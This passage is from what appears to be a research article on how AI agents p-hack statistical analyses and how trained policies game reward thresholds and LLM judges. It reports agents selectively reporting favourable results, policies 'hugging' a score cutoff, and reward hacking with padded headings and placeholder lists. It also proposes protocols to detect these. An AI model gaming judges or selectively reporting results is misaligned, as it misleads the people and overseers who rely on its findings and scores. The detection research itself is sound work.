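If the agent's choice doesn't depend on the result, a₁ equals a₀ and the p-value stays the same. In the restaurant data, Luna's original p-value was 0.025. Copies chose the same analysis in 12.6% of the favourable subsets (a₁) and 7.2% of the others (a₀), which raises the p-value to 0.043.

Selection was much stronger in the invented employment programme, where Luna's copies repeated the original choice in about 10% of favourable subsets and 0.3% of the others. At those rates, the correction raises a p-value of 0.01 to about 0.25. The corrected test found false effects in 5.1% of datasets, close to the intended 5%. But when the researchers added a moderate effect on employment, it detected an effect in only about half of the datasets, compared with 79% for a test chosen in advance.

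The method assumes that the agent selects roughly the same way on a small subset as on the full data. It also needs enough copies to repeat the original analysis, and they may not do so if the instructions are very open-ended.

### When agents hold back

Unlike the GPT models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 was no more likely to choose its original analysis of the restaurant data when the result looked favourable. On the full data, it explained that it hadn't led with the most compelling result because it had looked at about 30 and choosing the smallest p-value would exaggerate the evidence.

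Sonnet might have held back because it recognised the data, since it mentioned Card and Krueger's paper in about 19% of its logs. But when Gunsilius and colleagues disguised the variable names, places and years, they still found no significant selection. Sonnet reported false effects in 74% of the simulated trials, so its restraint evidently depended on the task. The two sets of instructions were similar, and it isn't clear what made the difference.

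Other experiments have tried to push agents towards a particular conclusion. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) told agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to hold one of two opposing beliefs about a question, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report. The two groups' results were almost the same in the first round but diverged in later rounds as the agents tried different kinds of analysis. The agents' choice of which model to report widened the gap further. On the immigration question, the gap in estimated effects was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views.

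This effect may already have disappeared. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment and found a similar gap with Sonnet 4.6, but none with Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna. Luna, whose assigned beliefs made no difference here, was also the model that reported significant results for 98% of the simulated trials. An agent can therefore be hard to push towards a political conclusion but still respond strongly to a request for something compelling.

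The wording of a request probably matters a good deal. Miao and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which explicit prompting led agents to inflate their estimates, while ordinary prompts and hints about the desired direction had only modest effects. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh et al., 2026) compared a neutral prompt with a biased one, using 20 runs of each. With Claude Code, two runs supported the hypothesis under the neutral prompt and five under the biased one. With Codex, the number went from three to four. These differences are small and could easily be due to chance.

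*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two projects in which agents did AI research and wrote papers about it. The agents began with more marketable claims but gave them up for negative findings. The researchers read the agents' code and the records of their model calls, and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to tell a better story. Some of the researchers' collaborators thought that settling on a negative result too early was similar to gaming. A negative result can be an easy way to finish a project, so a lack of impressive claims doesn't prove that an agent did its best. Two projects are also far too few to show a distribution.

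In all these studies, the agent does the searching, but a person can also use a language model to p-hack. Thomas, Gligoric and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, point out that a researcher who uses a model to label data can adjust the prompt or the output format until the result looks right. Bunching in published p-values could then reflect the researcher's choices, even if the model followed instructions exactly.

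### Full marks are not hugging

Judges often score responses with a rubric, a checklist of things a good response should do. A well-trained policy may get full marks on most of its responses, so the histogram of scores has a large spike at the maximum.

Suppose a rubric has ten yes-or-no items and the reward includes a bonus for scores of seven or more. If a policy satisfies each item 95% of the time, independently of the others, 60% of its responses score ten and only 1% score exactly seven. Threshold hugging would produce a spike at seven, but this spike is at ten because the scale ends there. Responses that are barely good enough for ten points receive the same score as far better ones, just as responses of very different natural lengths all stop at a length limit.

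If the bonus requires all ten points, the cutoff is also the top of the scale. The spike is then at the cutoff whatever the policy does, so the histogram can't show whether the responses are excellent or only just adequate. A longer or stricter rubric might separate the two.

Hugging can also occur within a rubric's individual items, where the total score doesn't show it. If one item asks whether a medical answer mentions side effects, the judge has to decide what counts as a mention. A policy could satisfy each item with a single vague sentence and score ten out of ten, far above the cutoff of seven, even though each part of the response was close to the minimum the judge would accept.

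Full marks may also come from the judge's mistakes. If a judge reliably overrates confident answers, training will produce more of them and scores will rise. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a policy earns more reward without doing the task better. It can happen with or without a cutoff, so a high pass rate alone doesn't show that a cutoff caused the gaming.

### When steps reduce gaming

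*Discretizing Reward Models* found that policies trained on scores grouped into steps showed less reward hacking than policies trained on the original scores, both in controlled experiments and in more natural training. We might have expected more gaming, because replacing a smooth reward with steps creates notches.

This is because the original scores contained meaningless differences. The researchers evaluate a reward model by how well it separates better responses from worse ones and how well it avoids separating responses that are equally good. To group the scores, they use Monte Carlo dropout, which scores the same response repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off. The spread of these scores roughly indicates how uncertain the model is. The method works on an existing reward model without further training.

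An example shows why the position of the steps matters. Suppose two equally good responses score 0.05 apart, and β is 0.1. With the raw score as the reward, the best policy makes the higher-scoring response 1.65 times as likely relative to the other. Now suppose a developer divides the scale into bands 0.2 wide and gives every response in a band the same reward. If the boundaries are placed without regard to the scores, there is a 75% chance that both responses fall in one band and the meaningless difference disappears. In the other 25% of cases, a boundary separates them, the difference in reward is 0.2, and the higher-scoring response becomes 7.4 times as likely relative to the other. The bands therefore leave the average difference in reward at 0.05 but concentrate it in fewer pairs.

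To do better, the developer has to place the boundaries so that few equally good responses fall on opposite sides. The paper proves that some groupings remove much of the oversensitivity while losing little of the model's ability to tell good responses from bad ones. This doesn't mean that every grouping will.

A hard gate has only one boundary, which developers may set for reasons such as keeping the pass rate at a useful level. If many equally good responses score between 0.65 and 0.75, a gate at 0.70 gives some of them the whole bonus and the rest nothing. With a bonus of 1 and β = 0.1, training would then favour those that pass by a factor of about 22,000. The gate would do much less harm if the judge rarely gave scores near 0.70, with nearly all poor responses below 0.5 and nearly all good ones above 0.9.

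## How could a trained model be tested for threshold hugging?

The protocol below is a new proposal built from established methods. A laboratory has trained a language model with the hard gate at 0.70 and wants to know whether the gate changed the distribution of scores near 0.70 and whether the responses that now pass are better. Unlike an economist, the laboratory can produce the counterfactual density by retraining the model without the gate.

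### Control runs

The easiest control to use is the reference policy, because the laboratory already has it and only needs to sample and score its responses. But comparing it with the trained model picks up every effect of training, including those unrelated to a threshold. The reference policy in the earlier example has an average score of 0.6. If training rewards only the judge's score, with β at 0.1 and no gate, the formula for the best policy gives a mean of 0.7. The share of responses scoring between 0.70 and 0.75 rises from 9% to 19%, so the comparison would show an excess just above 0.70 even though training had no cutoff there.

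A second training run without the gate avoids this mistake. It uses the same data, judge, training length and other rewards, so any difference between the runs comes from the gate or from chance. The laboratory must pay for another full run and decide what replaces the bonus. If nothing replaces it, the comparison measures the gate's whole effect, but a model with no other reward has nothing to learn and stays at the reference policy. If the raw score replaces it, the comparison tests the gate against the obvious alternative, but it mixes two changes because the control also earns more for every improvement above 0.70.

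A run with the cutoff moved to 0.60 keeps the bonus and changes only where it starts. If the density jumps at 0.70 in the original run but not in the new one, the position of the cutoff must be causing the jump. This test also requires a full training run, and passing is easier at 0.60, so the two models may differ in other ways.

Moving the cutoff up would work less well than moving it down, because it would leave almost no responses to examine near 0.70. With a bonus of 1 and β at 0.1, a model trained with a cutoff of 0.80 should score below 0.80 only about 0.2% of the time. With a cutoff of 0.60, about 10% of responses should score within 0.01 of 0.70.

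Training is partly random, so even two runs with identical settings differ somewhat. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) compared reward designs over 54 random seeds on a 0.6-billion-parameter model. One design's advantage was only one to two percentage points, which a single pair of runs could easily have missed. In a related comparison, an advantage that was clear at one training budget disappeared at twice that budget, so a laboratory should compare its models at several points in training. Dozens of repeats are affordable for a small model, but one control run may be the most that anyone will pay for with a frontier model. The result would then be stronger evidence about that pair of models than about hard gates in general.

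### Four measurements

The laboratory should save the judge's scores, not just its pass/fail verdicts, because the verdicts stay the same if every score moves proportionally closer to the cutoff without crossing it (Cole, 2026, *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*). Threshold hugging can look exactly like this. Cole constructed 14 such changes in a judge's scores on mathematics and science answers. All 14 were visible with three grades, but none was visible in the pass/fail verdicts.

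With the scores saved, four measurements describe what happened near the cutoff:

- The density jump at 0.70 comes from a two-bin comparison or a McCrary-type test.
- The excess mass is the share of the gated model's responses between 0.70 and 0.75, minus the same share for the ungated model.
- The narrow-band share is the fraction of passing responses that score below 0.75.
- The decay rate describes how quickly the gated model's density falls above 0.70, relative to the reference policy's.

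A logistic regression can estimate the decay rate without any bins. The analyst pools the passing responses from both models and uses the score alone to predict which model wrote each one. The coefficient on the score is the slope of the log density ratio. If it is −20, the ratio of the gated model's density to the reference policy's halves with every 0.035 increase in score.

The table shows what the four measurements should be under different rewards. The reference policy is the same throughout, the bonus is 1 and β is 0.1. The penalty for higher scores is 2 per unit, and the reward for higher scores is 1 per unit.

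| What the reward favours | Density jump | Responses from 0.70 to 0.75: gated, ungated | Narrow-band share | Density above 0.70, relative to the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing | 10 | 58%, 9% | 58% | keeps its shape |
| Passing, with a cost for higher scores | 10 | 80%, 0.1% | 83% | halves every 0.035 |
| Passing, and higher scores too | 10 | 38%, 19% | 38% | doubles every 0.07 |
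| Higher scores only | 0 | 19%, 19% | 38% | doubles every 0.07 |

A jump that the control lacks shows that the gate is pushing scores past the cutoff. It indicates hugging only if the narrow-band share also rises above the reference policy's 58% and the density falls faster above the cutoff. If scores rise with no jump and no excess mass, the model has improved broadly and the gate contributed little. Most developers probably hope for the result in the third row, because the gate removes failures while the rest of the reward keeps raising scores.

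The table also shows why the test needs both controls. In the second row, the penalty for higher scores applies with or without the gate, so the narrow-band share is 83% in the ungated model too. Comparing only the passing responses from those two models would show no hugging, even though 80% of the gated model's responses are in the band and almost none of the ungated model's are. Comparison with the ungated model shows that the gate moved the responses into the band, and comparison with the reference policy shows that something then kept them from scoring higher.

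Real results will be less tidy. If the judge is inconsistent, the jump disappears and the laboratory has to rely on excess mass. The density can also fall faster because the policy has collapsed onto a few responses that happen to score about 0.72. Reading a sample of the responses in the band, or counting how many are near-copies, would help distinguish collapse from a cost.

Some gates have more than one condition. In *EverydayBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday digital work, a run passes if its overall score is at least 85% and no part of the rubric scores below 3. Combining such scores into one distance from the boundary can hide manipulation. In one of Crippa's simulations, people raised one score to qualify and changed the other to avoid qualifying. Tests based on distance detected this manipulation no more often than they raised false alarms, while tests that kept the two scores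 separate detected it.

### Judges with favourite numbers

A cluster of scores at 0.70 may exist because the judge tends to give 0.70. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) changed only the numerical scale and kept the responses, instructions, criteria and judge the same. After they converted all the scores to a scale from 0 to 100, 14.2% differed by more than 10 points from those given on a scale from 0 to 5.

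Some scales had much larger effects. On the 0-to-5 scale, the judge gave the maximum in 78.9% of 2,284 evaluations. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, its most common score was 7.0 (only 80 points after conversion), which it gave 58.5% of the time. The judge seems biased toward a round number near the top over the maximum itself. A gate at 7.0 on that scale would have more than half of all scores exactly at its cutoff before any training.

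The preference varies between judges. When Kim and colleagues switched from the 0-to-5 scale to a 0.74-to-1.48 scale, 5% of scores from Qwen3.7-Plus moved by more than 10 points, compared with 99% from the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of rubric levels without changing their descriptions, and found that this affected every judge it tested to some degree.

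Heaping can mimic hugging even when the policy has not responded to the threshold. Suppose 100 responses belong in each bin of width 0.01 from 0.68 to 0.72, but the judge rounds half of them to 0.70. The bins then hold 50, 50, 250 and 50. The density ratio at the 0.70 cutoff is 5, a jump of 1.6 in log density, and the passing responses cluster just above the cutoff.

The rounding also affects training, because it gives the bonus to 100 responses that belonged below 0.70 and so makes them more common. If the gate multiplies the density above the cutoff by 7.4, a jump of 2, the total jump becomes 3.6. The ungated model still has the jump of 1.6 from rounding, so subtracting it from the total leaves the gate's contribution of 2. This works if the judge rounds both models' responses in the same way, which is likely when they write in similar styles.

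A laboratory without a control run has to use weaker remedies. Placebo cutoffs at 0.60 and 0.80 would show whether a judge favours tenths in general, but not whether it favours 0.70 in particular. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found a preference for 4 on a short scale, which a placebo test at 3 would have missed.

Economists often combine placebo cutoffs with a "donut" analysis, which leaves out the observations nearest the cutoff. *The Causal Effect of First-Time Academic Failure on University Dropout* (2026) used both, along with a density test, to study students near a pass mark. For a gated model, an analyst could drop the scores of exactly 0.70 and check whether scores of 0.71 to 0.75 are still too common. But a policy that hugs the cutoff very tightly would also produce scores of exactly 0.70, so dropping the heap at that score may also remove the evidence of hugging.

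Tests for discrete scores, such as Frandsen's, can handle whole-number scores, but they would still flag a sharp natural peak at a common score as sorting unless the analyst allowed for it. The analyst would have to base that allowance on an ungated model's scores.

Averaging over the judge's score distribution can reduce heaping in the scores themselves. A language model assigns a probability to every possible score before it writes one. Suppose a judge gives one response a 40% chance of 6, a 50% chance of 7 and a 10% chance of 8, and another response a 10% chance of 6, a 50% chance of 7 and a 40% chance of 8. If the judge writes its most likely score, both get 7. If the probabilities are averaged instead, the responses get 6.7 and 7.3, so only the second would pass a gate at 7.

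*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that the average of a judge's score distribution predicted human preferences better than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. The benefit shrinks if the judge reasons in writing before it scores, because it then tends to settle on one number. On a scale from 0 to 1, reasoning reduced the typical spread of GPT-4o's score distribution from 0.103 to 0.039 on one benchmark. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) averages over a finer scale, such as 100 points instead of five, which makes the scores nearly continuous, although a noticeable number of ties remain.

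The running variable has to be the number that the gate compared with the cutoff, so the laboratory should start averaging before training. If the gate used the most likely score instead, the response with an average of 6.7 earned the bonus, and a histogram of averages would show no clean jump at 7.

Correcting the judge directly is harder. In *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026) asked five judges for random numbers, measured which numbers came up too often, and made those scores less likely during judging. This usually improved agreement with people on three of four tasks. On the fourth, rating how helpful a response is, most judges gave far too many 3s. But 3 had rarely come up as a random number, so the correction made it even more likely.

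Kim and colleagues had more success with an instruction to give the maximum score to any fully correct or excellent response. On the 6.2-to-7.2 scale, the share of scores that moved by more than 10 points fell from 65% to 3% for mathematics problems, but only from 97% to 72% for open-ended requests. Hard gates on judges' scores are most useful for open-ended work, so a laboratory can't rely on a better prompt to remove the heaps.

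### How many responses it takes

The two-bin test needs about 200 observations for an 80% chance of detecting a density ratio of 1.5. With that ratio, 60% of the responses in two equally wide bins around 0.70 should be in the upper one. The number needed to distinguish this from an even split, at the usual 5% level, is

n ≈ [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4))/(0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194

If the two bins hold 4% of all responses, the laboratory has to score about 5,000.

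The 4% figure is plausible for bins one percentage point wide. In *EverydayBench*, 54% of 1,463 runs passed with a cutoff of 75%, 32% with a cutoff of 85%, and 7% with a cutoff of 95%. These pass rates suggest that each bin held a little over 2% of runs on average, or slightly more than 4% for two bins. However, the minimum for each part of the rubric also affected which runs passed.

Laboratories often sample several responses to each prompt, and responses to the same prompt tend to get similar scores. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies a standard correction, the design effect:

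1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of responses per prompt and ρ is the correlation between them. With eight responses per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 3.1, so the laboratory needs about 15,500 responses instead of 5,000. The table repeats the calculation for other density ratios.

| Density ratio | Responses in the two bins | Total, one per prompt | Total, eight per prompt |
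|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 950 | 24,000 | 74,000 |
| 1.5 | 200 | 5,000 | 15,500 |
| 2 | 70 | 1,800 | 5,400 |

The estimates in the last column are conservative because they assume that all eight responses to a prompt could fall in the two bins together. If each response had an independent 4% chance of landing there, few would share the bins with another response to the same prompt, and 5,400 responses would be enough to detect a ratio of 1.5. The number needed is probably between these two estimates, because a prompt whose typical score is 0.70 will put several responses in the bins.

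The correlation could also be higher than 0.3. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 between repeated attempts at the same coding problems. At 0.6, the laboratory would need 26,000 responses for a ratio of 1.5. But those correlations are for whether a model solves a problem, which is probably more predictable than which side of 0.70 a borderline response falls on.

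A small pilot may not be enough to estimate this correlation. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that pilots are usually too small to estimate it well in medical trials that randomise whole groups. If new prompts are easy to obtain, the simplest solution is to use more of them and sample one response to each.

These totals are for a single model. To show that the gated model's jump is larger than the control's, the laboratory has to estimate both jumps, which takes nearly 400 responses in the bins from each model. That requires about 10,000 responses per model, even with only one per prompt.

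If the gate is strong, the bin below the cutoff may be empty by the end of training. Earlier checkpoints would have more failing responses, so the laboratory could track the jump as it grows while both bins still contain responses.

### Gaming or improvement?

The laboratory can score the same responses with a second judge that wasn't used in training to check whether those just above 0.70 deserve their scores, which a histogram can't show.

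In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this while training models to answer medical and scientific questions. The training judge, GPT-4o mini, checked each answer against a rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria the answer met. Every 20 steps, the researchers had both GPT-4o mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same answers to questions from a separate benchmark. They didn't train with the stronger judge because it cost 20 times as much.

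For the largest model tested on medical questions, both judges' scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 percentage points.

Yang and colleagues take opposite movement in the two judges' scores as the sign of gaming. They don't interpret the size of the gap, because one judge may be stricter, but a fixed difference in strictness can't make one score fall while the other rises. The stronger judge's errors might change as the policy changes, so they also looked at the answers. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria about structure but added little content.

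A laboratory could adapt this method to a gate by choosing the second judge's cutoff so that the ungated model passes equally often with both judges. Suppose the ungated model passes 40% of the time, and the gated model passes 90% of the time with the training judge but 60% with the second. The gate then raised the pass rate by 50 points with the training judge and 20 with the second. The 20-point rise is fairly good evidence of improvement, but the 30-point difference suggests that much of the rise with the training judge came from fitting that judge's scoring.

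Some loss is unavoidable even if the policy has learned no new tricks, because training selects responses that the training judge overrates. Comparing responses with equal training-judge scores can separate this selection effect from new tricks. For any one prompt, the formula for the best policy makes all responses with the same training-judge score more common by the same factor, compared with the ungated run. Selection alone therefore doesn't change the second judge's average at each training-judge score. If gated responses that score 0.72 with the training judge get lower marks from the second judge than ungated responses with the same score, the policy has probably learned a way to raise scores that the ungated run didn't find.

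The laboratory can use the same data to compare responses just above and just below the cutoff. For the ungated model, the second judge should rate responses with training-judge scores of 0.70 to 0.75 slightly higher than those with scores of 0.65 to 0.70. For a gated model that games the training judge, the second judge may rate responses that just pass no higher than those that just fail. This pattern would resemble the inflated scores in New York's exams. *Donor's Deferral and Return Behavior* (2019) suggests following up a suspicious density test by checking whether other characteristics also change abruptly at the cutoff. For model responses, the laboratory could compare length, number of headings and use of stock phrases.

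Rerunning the training judge is a poor substitute for using a second judge. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten repeated ratings by one model carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, because the model kept making the same mistakes. A stronger judge from another developer is likely to make some different mistakes but may share others. Ishihara and Sawada define manipulation as a recorded score differing from a latent one, and no judge can observe the latent score directly. Where people will rely on the responses, human experts should check at least a sample from each side of the cutoff.

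### Hidden and random cutoffs

A developer who knows a test's cutoff can train a model to land just past it. *The Metacognitive Probe* (Oliveira, 2026) describes a benchmark that compares models' stated confidence with their accuracy. One task deducts up to 20 points if a model's confidence hardly varies between questions, and up to 10 if its range is too narrow. The deductions shrink steadily to zero as the variation reaches a threshold, so the thresholds are kinks rather than notches. To try to prevent developers from training to these thresholds, Oliveira left the exact values out of the main paper, although the released code contains them.

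For the next round, Oliveira plans to choose the thresholds at random, lock them before scoring and publish them once the leaderboard is final. The standard deviation of a model's confidence will have to reach 8, 10 or 12, and the range 48, 50 or 52. This would stop a developer from aiming at one exact value, but a model with a standard deviation of 12 and a range of 52 would avoid the deductions whatever the draw. Oliveira also plans to derive the choice from the date and name of the round, so anyone who can guess those could calculate the thresholds in advance. A secret random number would be safer.

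Random cutoffs would have a similar effect in training. Suppose a developer draws a new cutoff between 0.65 and 0.75 at each step. A response that scores 0.65 almost never passes, one that scores 0.70 passes half the time, and one that scores 0.75 always passes. On average, the bonus is a ramp with a kink at each end, so the density of scores should have no jump. If each extra 0.01 of score carries a penalty of 0.02 but raises the expected bonus by 0.1 on the ramp and by nothing beyond it, scores should peak at 0.75. Randomising the cutoff would therefore move the hugging to the top of the range instead of removing it. With GRPO, all the responses in a group should also have the same cutoff, or the method will compare rewards based on different cutoffs. When Yang and colleagues randomly dropped criteria from their rubrics, they likewise used the same criteria for every response to a prompt.

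A laboratory could learn more by randomising the cutoff and telling the model what it is. During training, each prompt would state the score needed for the bonus, drawn at random from, say, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, and the gate would use that cutoff. The judge shouldn't see the cutoff, since it might affect the scores. After training, the laboratory would give the model the same new prompts once with each cutoff and compare the three score distributions.

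If the scores cluster just above whichever cutoff the prompt states, the model is adjusting the quality of its answers to the cutoff. If all three distributions are the same, the model has learned a general level of quality. Neither heaping at 0.70 nor the difficulty of the prompts can explain a cluster that moves with the stated cutoff. This experiment needs only one training run, but it shows what a model does when the prompt states the cutoff, which doesn't happen in ordinary training. A developer would still need the control runs to measure the effect of an existing gate.
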